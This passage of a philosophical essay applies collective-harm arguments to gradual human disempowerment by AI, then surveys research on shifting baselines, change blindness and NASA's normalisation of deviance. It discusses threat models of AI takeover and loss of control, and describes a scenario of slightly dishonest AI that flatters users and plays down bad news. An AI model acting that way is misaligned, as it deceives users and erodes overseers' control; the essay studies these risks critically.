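Someone could avoid this conclusion by saying that the travellers who moved down suffer more as a group, though none of them suffers more individually. Carlson and his co-authors take this seriously, because a group can sometimes have more of something when no member does. For example, two people can understand more between them after one forgets something they both knew and learns something new. So they offer another argument. Suppose that 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever makes a difference to a person. Dee gains 100 drops and Ed loses 99, so Dee suffers less and Ed no more. Then Ed gains 100 and Dee loses 99, so Ed suffers less and Dee no more. Each change reduced their suffering, but together the changes gave each of them only one extra drop, which was supposed to make no difference.

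This is strong evidence that some drop makes a difference, but Carlson and colleagues think Barnett concluded too much from it when he said that the travellers will suffer more if someone keeps her pint. The argument shows only that there is a threshold somewhere between no drops and 10,000, and her pint may not be the one that crosses it. Like Kagan's customer, she has only a chance of making a difference.

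### A threshold with no exact location

There might still be a threshold even if the boundary is vague. Supervaluation, one way to reason about vague terms, counts a claim as true if it holds on every reasonable way of making the term precise. Suppose we could reasonably draw the line for "in pain" at any turn from 200 to 300. Wherever we draw it, there is a first painful turn, so it's true that some turn starts the pain. But "turn 250 starts the pain" holds on only one way of drawing the line, so it is neither true nor false, and the same goes for every other turn in the range.

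Regan describes two alternatives. According to the epistemic theory, the pain starts at one exact turn, though nobody can know which. According to degree theorists, the claim "this turn makes no difference" is almost but not completely true at every turn, so the small departures from truth can add up. This begins to resemble Parfit's view that each torturer does a little harm.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the epistemic theory of vagueness, supervaluation and three-valued logic all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. This supports Kagan's conclusion, but not in the form he wanted, because the threshold need not be perceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, an act can cross the threshold without doing morally relevant harm. Comparing two neighbouring levels with a third would help if it always revealed a difference between them,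 but Gunnemyr doubts that it does.

Hedden accepts that non-triggering cases can arise when outcomes are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. For example, a town might gain some parking and lose some quiet every year. Each year's town might be no worse than the last, and the final one still worse than the first. Hedden argues that, on one theory of how to choose between such outcomes, a person who cares only about effects can still have reason to refuse a step. Carlson and his co-authors doubt that parity applies to the drops of water, since it usually arises when outcomes differ in several respects and a drop changes only one. Non-triggering cases may therefore be more likely where a harm involves several kinds of loss than where it is just pain.

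### Counting an act together with others

Spiekermann accepts that a single turn may never make a felt difference, but still wants to condemn it for its effects. If the victim always feels two extra turns but never feels one, each torturer belongs to many pairs whose turns the victim would feel together. When the other member of a pair might or might not turn the switch, Spiekermann says that a torturer who turns it contributes to expected harm, because the victim may feel their two turns together.

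This isn't expected harm in Kagan's sense, because one more turn makes no felt difference however many other torturers act, so averaging over those possibilities still gives zero. Spiekermann recognizes this and says that his proposal, which he offers as a sketch, needs a non-standard idea of an act's consequences. It improves on Parfit's original group explanation by distinguishing choices that are still open from those that aren't. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons and nothing can undo it, he thinks it is permissible for the last one to press his. Likewise, a man who pours a pint of water into a flood does nothing wrong if the amount of floodwater is already settled and his pint can't tip anything over a threshold.

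### Judging the next step

Suppose a factory owner wants to empty one more barrel of waste into a lake. If he knows nothing about how much the lake can take, Kagan's formula gives the barrel's expected harm as its average share of the total harm. If he has good evidence that the lake is far from its limit, Budolfson's objection applies and the barrel's expected harm may be close to zero. But Richard's margin is restored every month, whereas a lake that never clears its waste has less room after each barrel. So even if the owner is right about his own barrel, the next owner has to redo the calculation.

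A long record of harmless barrels isn't necessarily reassuring. If the limit is equally likely to be at any barrel from the first to the hundredth, the first has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing it. After 90 barrels without harm, only ten possibilities remain, so the next barrel has a 1 in 10 chance. The record would be more reassuring if the limit might well be in the thousands.

If the harm has no sharp boundary, Nefsky's objection means that the owner can't assume his barrel has any chance of being decisive. He would then need another reason to hold back, and Nefsky doubts that fairness or group membership can provide one unless his act could play a significant part in bringing about the harm. Barnett, Hedden and Chappell would tell him to assume that some barrel makes a difference and that it could be his. Philosophers haven't settled this, and *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's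 approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons.

The owner may also say that the other factories will ruin the lake whatever he does. If that is certain, Spiekermann's view gives him no reason to hold back, and Chappell, in *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), agrees that there is no point in trying to cooperate with people who are sure to refuse. But it is hard to be certain about barrels that nobody has emptied yet. Kagan also notes that one person's act can encourage others to do the same, and that this effect may be decisive. If the other owners are watching him, his decision may affect many more barrels than his own.

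## Tracing how small losses of control could add up

When an office lets software draft its letters, nobody can perceive any loss of human influence over the world, but a million such decisions might leave people with very little influence. Parfit's torturers cause pain in the same way, through a thousand turns of a switch, each too slight for the victim to feel. Kasirzadeh draws a similar comparison with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly. So an office can't justify handing over one more task just by saying that nobody will notice.

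But unlike the torturers, who feel none of the shocks they give, people who hand tasks to AI will lose influence themselves if the losses add up. They are more like Parfit's fishermen, who emptied their own lake. Each would be better off if everyone stopped, but each still gains by carrying on while the others do.

A handover also benefits residents, who get a reply the same day instead of waiting ten weeks. Adding up the effects of many handovers therefore means weighing the gains against the losses, and the total may be good. The torturers' case needs no such weighing, because the victims get nothing in return for their pain.

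Most importantly, one handover changes the reasons for the next, whereas one turn of the switch doesn't make another more tempting. Once a planning office has lost its experienced planners, ranking applications by hand would mean hiring and training new ones, so the software looks like better value than it did when the office bought it. This can start before any handover. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes adopting AI more necessary. Judging a single step therefore means counting both its own effect and the later steps it makes more likely.

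### Why institutions need people

People deliberately steer their economies and governments by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these institutions can't function without people's labour and thought, though this influence is less visible. They say it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

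In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee whenever she likes because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. This system works even if nobody in the coffee trade cares about the customer, but it may stop working for her if nobody needs anything she can do.

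Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which numbers to add. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do the narrow tasks and the rest, leaving displaced workers without more complex work to move into. The rest of their argument depends on this premise. It becomes much weaker if people remain better than AI at even a modest range of valuable work, because institutions will then go on needing them.

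If the premise holds, every firm faces the same pressure as the hammer maker who had to buy robots or go out of business. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for human workers, and AI has few equivalent costs. Governments face similar pressure from their rivals. They have another motive as well, because an AI system under their control won't take bribes, build up its own power base or refuse an order on principle.

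### How the economy, culture and the state could drift

Most people get their money from work. If AI does that work and governments don't redistribute money on an unprecedented scale, people will have less to spend, so companies will have less reason to make what people want. AI systems may also take over decisions about whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier to use. Markets don't prevent this, because they supply whatever buyers will pay for, whether or not it benefits people.

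Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Harmful ideas have often spread widely, but a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas by themselves, that limit no longer applies. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. People could then bring out a similar character in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, which makes it a weaker example of AI systems spreading ideas by themselves.

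A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. This has given ordinary people leverage even over governments that didn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that relying on their citizens made states more responsive to them. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

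Rentier states show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. They get most of their income from outside sources, such as oil revenue, rather than from taxes. Citizens who pay no tax are less involved in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect in any country. AI could also go further than oil by replacing soldiers and police. Even an oil state has to employ people in these jobs, and they can refuse to act against a crowd.

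This is evidence of a tendency rather than a law. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But its government still relies on its citizens' taxes and work, so we can't infer from Norway what a state would do if it needed neither.

### How a remedy can move the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep one another in check, because influence between them can run in either direction. A state can regulate companies and a culture can shame a government, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

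Even a sensible remedy may leave people vulnerable in another way. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Households can still buy food and pay rent, but their living standards now depend on the state continuing to treat them well. The state has less reason to do so, because it no longer depends on them for money.

A government could protect people from manipulative AI content, but doing so would give it great power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more vulnerable to whatever was manipulating the voters.

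The argument shows only that remedies can backfire. Most rich countries already support large numbers of people who pay little tax, and those people haven't lost the vote. Unlike in the AI scenario, though, these governments still need many other citizens to work. Kulveit and colleagues don't think action is hopeless, and they propose ways to measure and protect human influence.

### How growth can hide the loss

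Relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, could look like success. Suppose people start out directing all the spending in an economy. Their spending then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, because AI systems direct more and more of it. After twenty years people would be spending almost 50% more than at the start, but they would direct only about 22% of the economy. A family that compared its income with the previous year's would see an improvement every time. These figures are invented, but any lasting gap between the two growth rates would eventually have the same effect.

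Wages may be misleading too. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. For years, people who took rising pay as a sign that workers were still needed would be right, but the change would then come too suddenly for that sign to warn them.

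The state could similarly improve, with less crime, less corruption and quicker services, while citizens lost the ability to change what it does. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but these peoples have little influence over the countries they live in.

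### Other ways for damage to build up

Kasirzadeh's account ends in a crisis, while the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't need one. In her model, different AI systems cause local disturbances, such as an error that spreads to every system relying on the same data. These disturbances travel along particular connections, such as from automated trading to the wider economy, and make one another worse where they meet. A government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, then respond with more surveillance. Over time, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disturbance is more likely to add to the damage than to fade away.

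In Kasirzadeh's account, the important loss is a society's ability to recover from shocks, and this loss may not show until a shock comes. A society could look much the same from year to year while the shock needed to bring it down got smaller. She doesn't estimate where the breaking point is, so for now her model explains how a collapse could happen but can't be used to judge how close one is. She calls for simulations and research into early warning signals.

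Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, looks more closely at how one harm can make another worse. In a polycrisis, several harms interact, and the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone. For two harms A and B,

harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

He thinks this could happen because some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to one emergency uses up the money and staff needed for another, as happened in the British health service during Covid. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act may know the least about the damage. If disinformation keeps people from agreeing on what is wrong, they will struggle to agree on a solution.

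Bales describes several disasters that could follow. In one, the most powerful groups have handed most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as GDP. Another is a deliberate takeover by AI, which he thinks would be easier in a society that had already been through a polycrisis. If he is right, gradual loss of control can make a sudden takeover easier, because an AI system that already ran much of the economy would need less skill and take less risk to seize the rest.

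He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, and admits that harms can also interact helpfully. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to strict rules that prevent other harms. His paper gives good reason to look for interactions between harms, but not to assume that most of those interactions make things worse.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have a mathematical model in which AI that gives good advice causes harm. According to MIT's summary of their 2026 working paper, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for instance, needs to know how shares and bonds work in general, as well as her own income, plans and tolerance for risk. People usually learn both together, and this adds to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who solves a rare bug and posts the solution online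 mostly helps other people.

AI can give people advice that fits their situation, so they have less reason to study the subject themselves. Each person who stops learning reduces shared knowledge only slightly, much as each of Parfit's donors holds back only a thousandth of a pint from each wounded man. But general knowledge goes out of date and needs constant renewal. When it falls below a certain level, people find learning less worthwhile, so they contribute less and the shared knowledge shrinks further. In the worst case, useful general knowledge gradually disappears, and the AI's personal advice loses its value because people no longer understand enough to apply it.

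An invented example, much simpler than the researchers' model, shows how people could fail to see this coming. A profession's shared knowledge stands at 100 points and loses 10% a year as it goes out of date. Its members add 10 points a year, which keeps it at 100. If it falls below 60, they find learning pointless and stop. Suppose they start to rely on AI and add only 5 points a year. Knowledge falls by 5 points in the first year but by only about 1 point in the fifteenth, so the decline seems to be levelling off. In the sixteenth year it drops below 60 and everyone stops learning. Knowledge falls by about 6 points the next year and keeps declining because nobody is adding to it.

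In the researchers' model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. Collapse is less likely where people share what they learn through good forums and professional networks, where training is compulsory, or where AI adds new knowledge of its own, though this last effect has to be very strong to prevent any loss. These results follow from the model's assumptions. Evidence is needed to establish how much people cut back on learning when they have good AI, and how much AI adds to shared knowledge.

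### A series that loses 3% a quarter

It is easier to compare these accounts with some numbers. Imagine a public body that makes a fixed number of important decisions each quarter. At the start, people in fact make all of them, so their share is 100. Every quarter the share falls by 3% of what remains. After n quarters it is

share = 100 × 0.97ⁿ

Nobody has measured this. It is an invented series with a deliberately simple rule.

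| Time | Share of decisions people make | Points lost in the latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – |
| 1 year | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 78.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 54.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 29.6 | 0.9 |

People still make more than half of the decisions after five years, but only about 30% after ten. Their share never falls by more than 3 percentage points in a quarter, and the quarterly losses get smaller, so a manager who looked only at the latest change might think the problem was going away.

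The series has a constant rate of loss, which the accounts of accumulation give us reason to doubt. If each handover makes the next more attractive, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the rate should rise. Suppose it starts at 3% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every quarter. The share after ten years is then about 13 instead of 30. On Kasirzadeh's account, the gradual decline might end early in a crash, because the body has become too fragile to survive some ordinary shock. And if the staff's knowledge has collapsed by then, a share of 30 may be very hard to raise again, even if everyone wants to.

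### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to resist, whereas the argument so far assumes that they mostly let it happen. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback only where it makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers. In the past, people have fought back against machines that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Workers whose jobs are now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

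People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise transform politics before such AI exists, and perhaps stop anyone from building it. He calls this a "social singularity". He also expects the effects of AI to differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

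In the invented series, if protests halve the rate of loss once the share falls to 60, the share still drops to about 42 after ten years. If people instead take back 1.5 points every quarter from the beginning, the share is about 65 after ten years and never falls below 50, because at 50 they win back as much each quarter as they lose. Losses of control therefore go on adding up unless the resistance is strong and lasting enough to match them.

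Jedlička is right about what these papers emphasise, but his criticism goes too far. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and redistribution at length, and argue that these can fail or backfire. Resistance also depends on leverage. A strike hurts an employer who needs the workers, and a riot worries a government whose police might refuse to put it down, but Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing exactly this kind of power. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

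People who have lost their jobs are more likely to protest than people whose incomes are rising while their influence shrinks. Jedlička expects some people to become loyal to AI because they love it or because it pays their wages, and to oppose those who want to restrict it. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort while their mothers were away.

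He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them, and that crushing a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. His best point is that a long, smooth decline is only one of many possible paths. That is a good reason to be less confident in any particular forecast, but a violent struggle over AI would hardly be reassuring, since people might lose it.

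### Whether owners and laws would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity would lose control of the economy. It argues that someone owns the companies and the computers, so if AI systems aren't paid, their earnings go to the owners, who are people. Competition pushes owners to let AI manage their money, but not obviously to give it away. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them.

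On this view, a small number of people would probably become extremely powerful. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If they had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them before they lost control, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. The notes estimate that a world in which AI does what its developers intend but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

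This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but most people still could. A citizen who can no longer affect her government is disempowered whether an AI system or a billionaire has taken her place. Bales also counts extreme and lasting concentration of power as a possible existential catastrophe, because a world under a few dictators or monopolies would probably never become as good as it could have been.

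The same notes describe how even the powerful might lose control. In this scenario, about twenty companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The AI is slightly dishonest and sometimes follows its own preferences, but it isn't trying to seize power. Customers like AI that flatters them and plays down bad news, so companies sell it. People who profit from giving AI more freedom come to believe that it deserves it. People who worry about this start fewer AI companies and lose their share of the economy to those who don't worry. Honest advisers still exist in this scenario, but most people choose not to listen to them.

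Others put their trust in the law. Society could already overpower any individual easily, yet most people don't fear their neighbours, because the law protects them. Pensioners live on their savings and investments without doing any work that others need. People who owned land and shares might live alongside far more capable AI systems in the same way, and trade with them to everyone's benefit.

Such protection can work for a long time, but pensioners also have the support of younger people, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have no such reasons to support people unless developers gave them some. Laws also depend on the people who write, interpret and enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work, perhaps until people can't understand the rules they live under without its help. They note that even governments made up entirely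 of people have seized property and revoked rights.

People could also lose a great deal even if everyone obeyed the law, because a legal right to property doesn't guarantee that the property will remain enough to live on. If AI systems can use land and energy more profitably than people can, they can outbid people for both. The price of necessities would then rise, and people without enough capital would have to sell what they owned to live.

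### Whether AI is too unreliable or too fast

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI is too unreliable to take over the world, because a takeover would need a long run of successes against opposition. A system that succeeds on 80% of its attempts has only a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row. In one test on real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but only 29% of the time on all five of five attempts. Companies that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) keep them under close control because of this unreliability. In a study of teams building such agents, 68% of the agents already in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

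Skorburg still takes gradual disempowerment seriously despite AI's mistakes, because he expects AI to become reliable enough for people to trust it with important decisions. He thinks this will happen mostly because organisations will rebuild their work around what AI can do. Waymo made its driverless taxis reliable partly by starting in a few Phoenix suburbs with new roads and predictable sunshine. An office could similarly standardise its forms and drop the unusual cases that only an experienced person could handle. The software would then work well, but the office would no longer be set up for people to do the job. Skorburg thinks such handovers, which are hard to reverse, are the most plausible existential risk from AI.

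This convincingly explains why failures may not deter organisations for long. His case against a takeover is weaker, because it rests on how AI performs now, and he admits that the gap between capability and reliability won't last forever. Organisations can also relax tight limits on AI gradually. A team that lets its agent take ten steps this year may allow twenty next year if nothing has gone wrong.

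Bales assumes that change will be slow enough for people to engage with, at least if they have AI tools to help them, so his argument doesn't cover a world that changes completely within days or weeks. This assumption avoids a problem. If AI improves very quickly, it may seem strange to worry about gradual harm, because a sudden disaster might come first or society might change so fast that everyone would notice.

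But "gradual" means in many small steps, and the steps can come quickly. AI systems can also improve much faster than organisations hand decisions to them, because an office still has to sign contracts and wait for staff to retire. Even if handovers sped up, each one could remain small. If the invented public body lost 3% of its remaining share every month instead of every quarter, it would go through the same forty steps and reach 30 after three years and four months.

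A faster loss is easier to see but leaves less time to respond. At the monthly rate, the share falls from 100 to 69 in the first year, which would be hard to miss in an annual review if anyone was counting. At the quarterly rate, it falls only to 88.5, which is easier to overlook, but the body has ten annual reviews before the share reaches 30, compared with three at the monthly rate.

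## Why people miss slow change, and what makes them see it

Each annual review of the invented public body would show that people made about 11% fewer decisions than the year before. The tenth review would look no worse than any earlier one, and only someone who still had the figures from the start could see that people now made 70% fewer decisions. Anyone who compares each year only with the one before is using a shifting baseline, a reference level that moves with recent experience.

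### Fish that only the old remember

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in a one-page essay in 1995, and he discusses it in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its own careers as normal and measures later losses from there. If a stock shrank by 40% during each career, three successive generations would each report a 40% loss, and none would report the total loss of 78%.

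Pauly had anecdotes rather than measurements, and he thought scientists should take anecdotes more seriously. In one, a colleague's grandfather complained in the 1920s about the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

In later interviews in Mexico's Gulf of California, old fishers reported catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs, yet few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common. Old fishers have had more days on which to set a record, and they may exaggerate, but the exaggeration would have to be large to explain a factor of 25.

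The baseline shifted in the Gulf even though the old fishers still remembered the grouper, because the young fishers didn't base their idea of normal on those memories. If baselines shifted only when one generation replaced another, people could rely on their own memories to notice a loss that took ten years.

### How fast strange weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a baseline that moves much faster. They counted the posts about weather among 2.18 billion Twitter posts written by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared each county's weekly temperatures with its average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990, and checked how often the county had had similar weather in the previous 15 years.

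In cold seasons, people posted more about the weather when it was colder than usual. But once a county had been 3°C colder than usual for more than five years in a row, people there no longer posted more about it. Moore and colleagues estimated from this pattern that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years ago, and that what they experienced two to four years ago counts most.

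People apparently got used to extreme temperatures without minding them any less. The researchers scored the mood of posts that didn't mention weather, to check whether people had stopped posting about the cold because it no longer bothered them. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and still did so after five to ten years.

A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C a year, and people compare each year with the weather of about four years earlier. Every year will seem about 0.2°C warmer than normal, even the eightieth, which is 4°C warmer than the start. Ordinary variation between years easily hides a difference of 0.2°C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of this century's climate under high emissions, on average 26% of years were cooler than people would expect.

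Twitter posts show what people find worth mentioning, which may differ from what they know. A farmer may know that the winters have changed but have stopped posting about it years ago. The estimates for hot weather were also less precise than those for cold, and became much less certain when the researchers included drier places. The study covered only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

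If the same is true of AI, a spectacular failure would get far more attention than a steady handover of decisions. People might get used to the handover even more easily than to bad weather, because the weather made them unhappy, while the councillors in the planning office were pleased with their software.

### What happens to real frogs

Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will jump out of boiling water but sit in slowly warming water until it dies. They call the story apocryphal, and what biologists know about frogs mostly contradicts it.

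In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water. Frogs whose brains he had removed stayed put, while intact frogs tried to get out. A few years later another physiologist, Heinzmann, reported that even an intact frog would stay if the water warmed slowly enough, which conflicts with Goltz's result. More recently the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied heat tolerance in amphibians, rejected the legend that a frog will stay in slowly heated water. He said that when water warms by about 1°C a minute, a frog becomes increasingly active and escapes if it can. A frog dropped into boiling water is likely to be too badly hurt to jump. In any case, we couldn't learn much from an experiment on frogs about how people judge their institutions.

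### Watching a change as it happens

People can miss a change even while they are looking for it. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) asked volunteers to find the one thing that changed in a photograph. Some saw the picture dissolve into an altered version over 12 seconds, so that a chimney, for example, slowly faded away. Others saw the original for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. A separate group saw a single picture and guessed what might change.

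| What changed | Found when the pictures swapped instantly | Found during a slow dissolve | Found after a blank screen | Guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or disappeared | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| An object changed colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

Almost everyone could see these changes when they happened all at once, so they weren't too small to notice. Larger changes weren't reliably easier to find than smaller ones.

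When colours changed, volunteers who watched the entire change did worse at spotting it than those who saw only the beginning and the end. Simons and colleagues suggest that people expect a visible change to catch their eye, so they don't memorise the starting picture. One volunteer in a pilot study worked this out for herself, so she studied the first picture, shut her eyes until the film had finished, and then looked for differences.

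The evidence for this trick is thin. Each group had only 12 people, and the difference of ten percentage points was barely statistically significant. With objects, people noticed the slow dissolve slightly more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance, and a half-transparent chimney looks odd enough to attract attention. The results for faces fit the colour result better. When an expression in a realistic scene changed slowly, only 15% of observers noticed it in a single trial, about a third as many as when an interruption hid the change.

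A 12-second film tests attention, whereas noticing a change over ten years depends mainly on memory and records. But the experiments do give a reason to doubt anyone who says "I would have noticed", because the volunteers knew that something was changing, had nothing to do but find it, and still missed many of the changes.

### Whether small steps get past a watchdog

Auditors and regulators must both notice a change and decide whether to object to it. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to show that people object less when misconduct grows in small steps. In one experiment, 76 people judged estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, which always held about $10. Half saw estimates close to $10 for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14.

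The judges had a reason to be lenient, because they earned 4% of every estimate they approved. But they had to sign a statement that it was within 10% of the truth, and they risked a $5 penalty if a random check proved them wrong. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. Those who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. In a second experiment, people who had seen the slow rise also gave higher estimates of their own, averaging $11.14 compared with $10.23.

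Bazerman no longer stands by these results. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. The 52% and 24% figures are therefore not good evidence that watchdogs miss gradual misconduct.

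Other research leaves it unclear whether a watchdog who would reject one large step will accept the same change in small steps. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so straight away than when they had started with minor corruption. Both concern people's own conduct, not whether they object to somebody else's. *Why financial executives do bad things* studied auditors and found that they didn't react to whether an executive had started with smaller misdeeds.

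### How exceptions became normal at NASA

The best-known example of an organisation that got used to a danger is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan analysed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

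The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets had expected that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers tested how much damage a ring could take and still seal the joint, found plenty of margin, and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. More damage followed on later flights, and in 1985 one main ring failed to seal at all, so gas reached its backup. Each time, the engineers found a reason to think the next flight would be safe, and they judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance".

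Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and that each decision looked reasonable given the ones before it, so carelessness is a poor explanation. They also noticed the damage, measured it and wrote it down, so looking more closely wouldn't have helped. But they had stopped comparing the rings with the original design, in which any damage meant something was wrong. A team that lets its AI agent take twenty steps without approval because nothing went wrong at ten is reasoning in much the same way.

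The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued that it was too cold to fly. They couldn't prove it, partly because they looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, and some of those flights had launched in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. It found that all four launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or warmer.

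Vaughan's explanation comes from a detailed reconstruction of one disaster whose outcome she already knew. Organisations routinely accept small anomalies, and the ones that turn out to be harmless are rarely studied this closely. NASA had a second such disaster in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. NASA had seen foam fall on many earlier flights and had come to accept it. This makes her account more convincing for NASA, but two accidents at one agency don't show how often the pattern leads to disaster elsewhere.

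### Showing a trend as a series of losses

The way a slow change is presented can affect how large it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) asked people how much climate change had affected a fictional town. One group first saw a chart of the town's winter temperatures, which rose gradually. Another first saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains that the two sets of data had matching correlations, so the trend was equally strong in both.

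People who saw the lake chart thought the town had changed more. They even thought its temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. Across experiments with 799 people, the average difference in perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The effect also appeared in a follow-up with 247 people and data from real lakes.

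A second follow-up, with 398 people, suggested why. Viewers of the lake chart tended to see a sudden shift from a time when the lake froze to a time when it didn't, even when the underlying change was gradual. In a temperature chart, people could attribute the ups and downs to ordinary variation.

Part of the effect is therefore an illusion. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", and he is right that both charts represent the same amount of warming. But someone who wrongly concludes that the lake changed suddenly in 1990 may waste time looking for what happened that year. A chart's maker can also exaggerate a trend by choosing a threshold that the data have just crossed.

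The method also may not work on people living through the change. The participants saw many winters at a glance, while someone who lives beside the lake sees one a year. After ten years without ice, an open lake in January may seem as ordinary as the temperatures in Moore and colleagues' data. And a higher rating on a questionnaire doesn't mean that people will act.

### Rules for keeping watch

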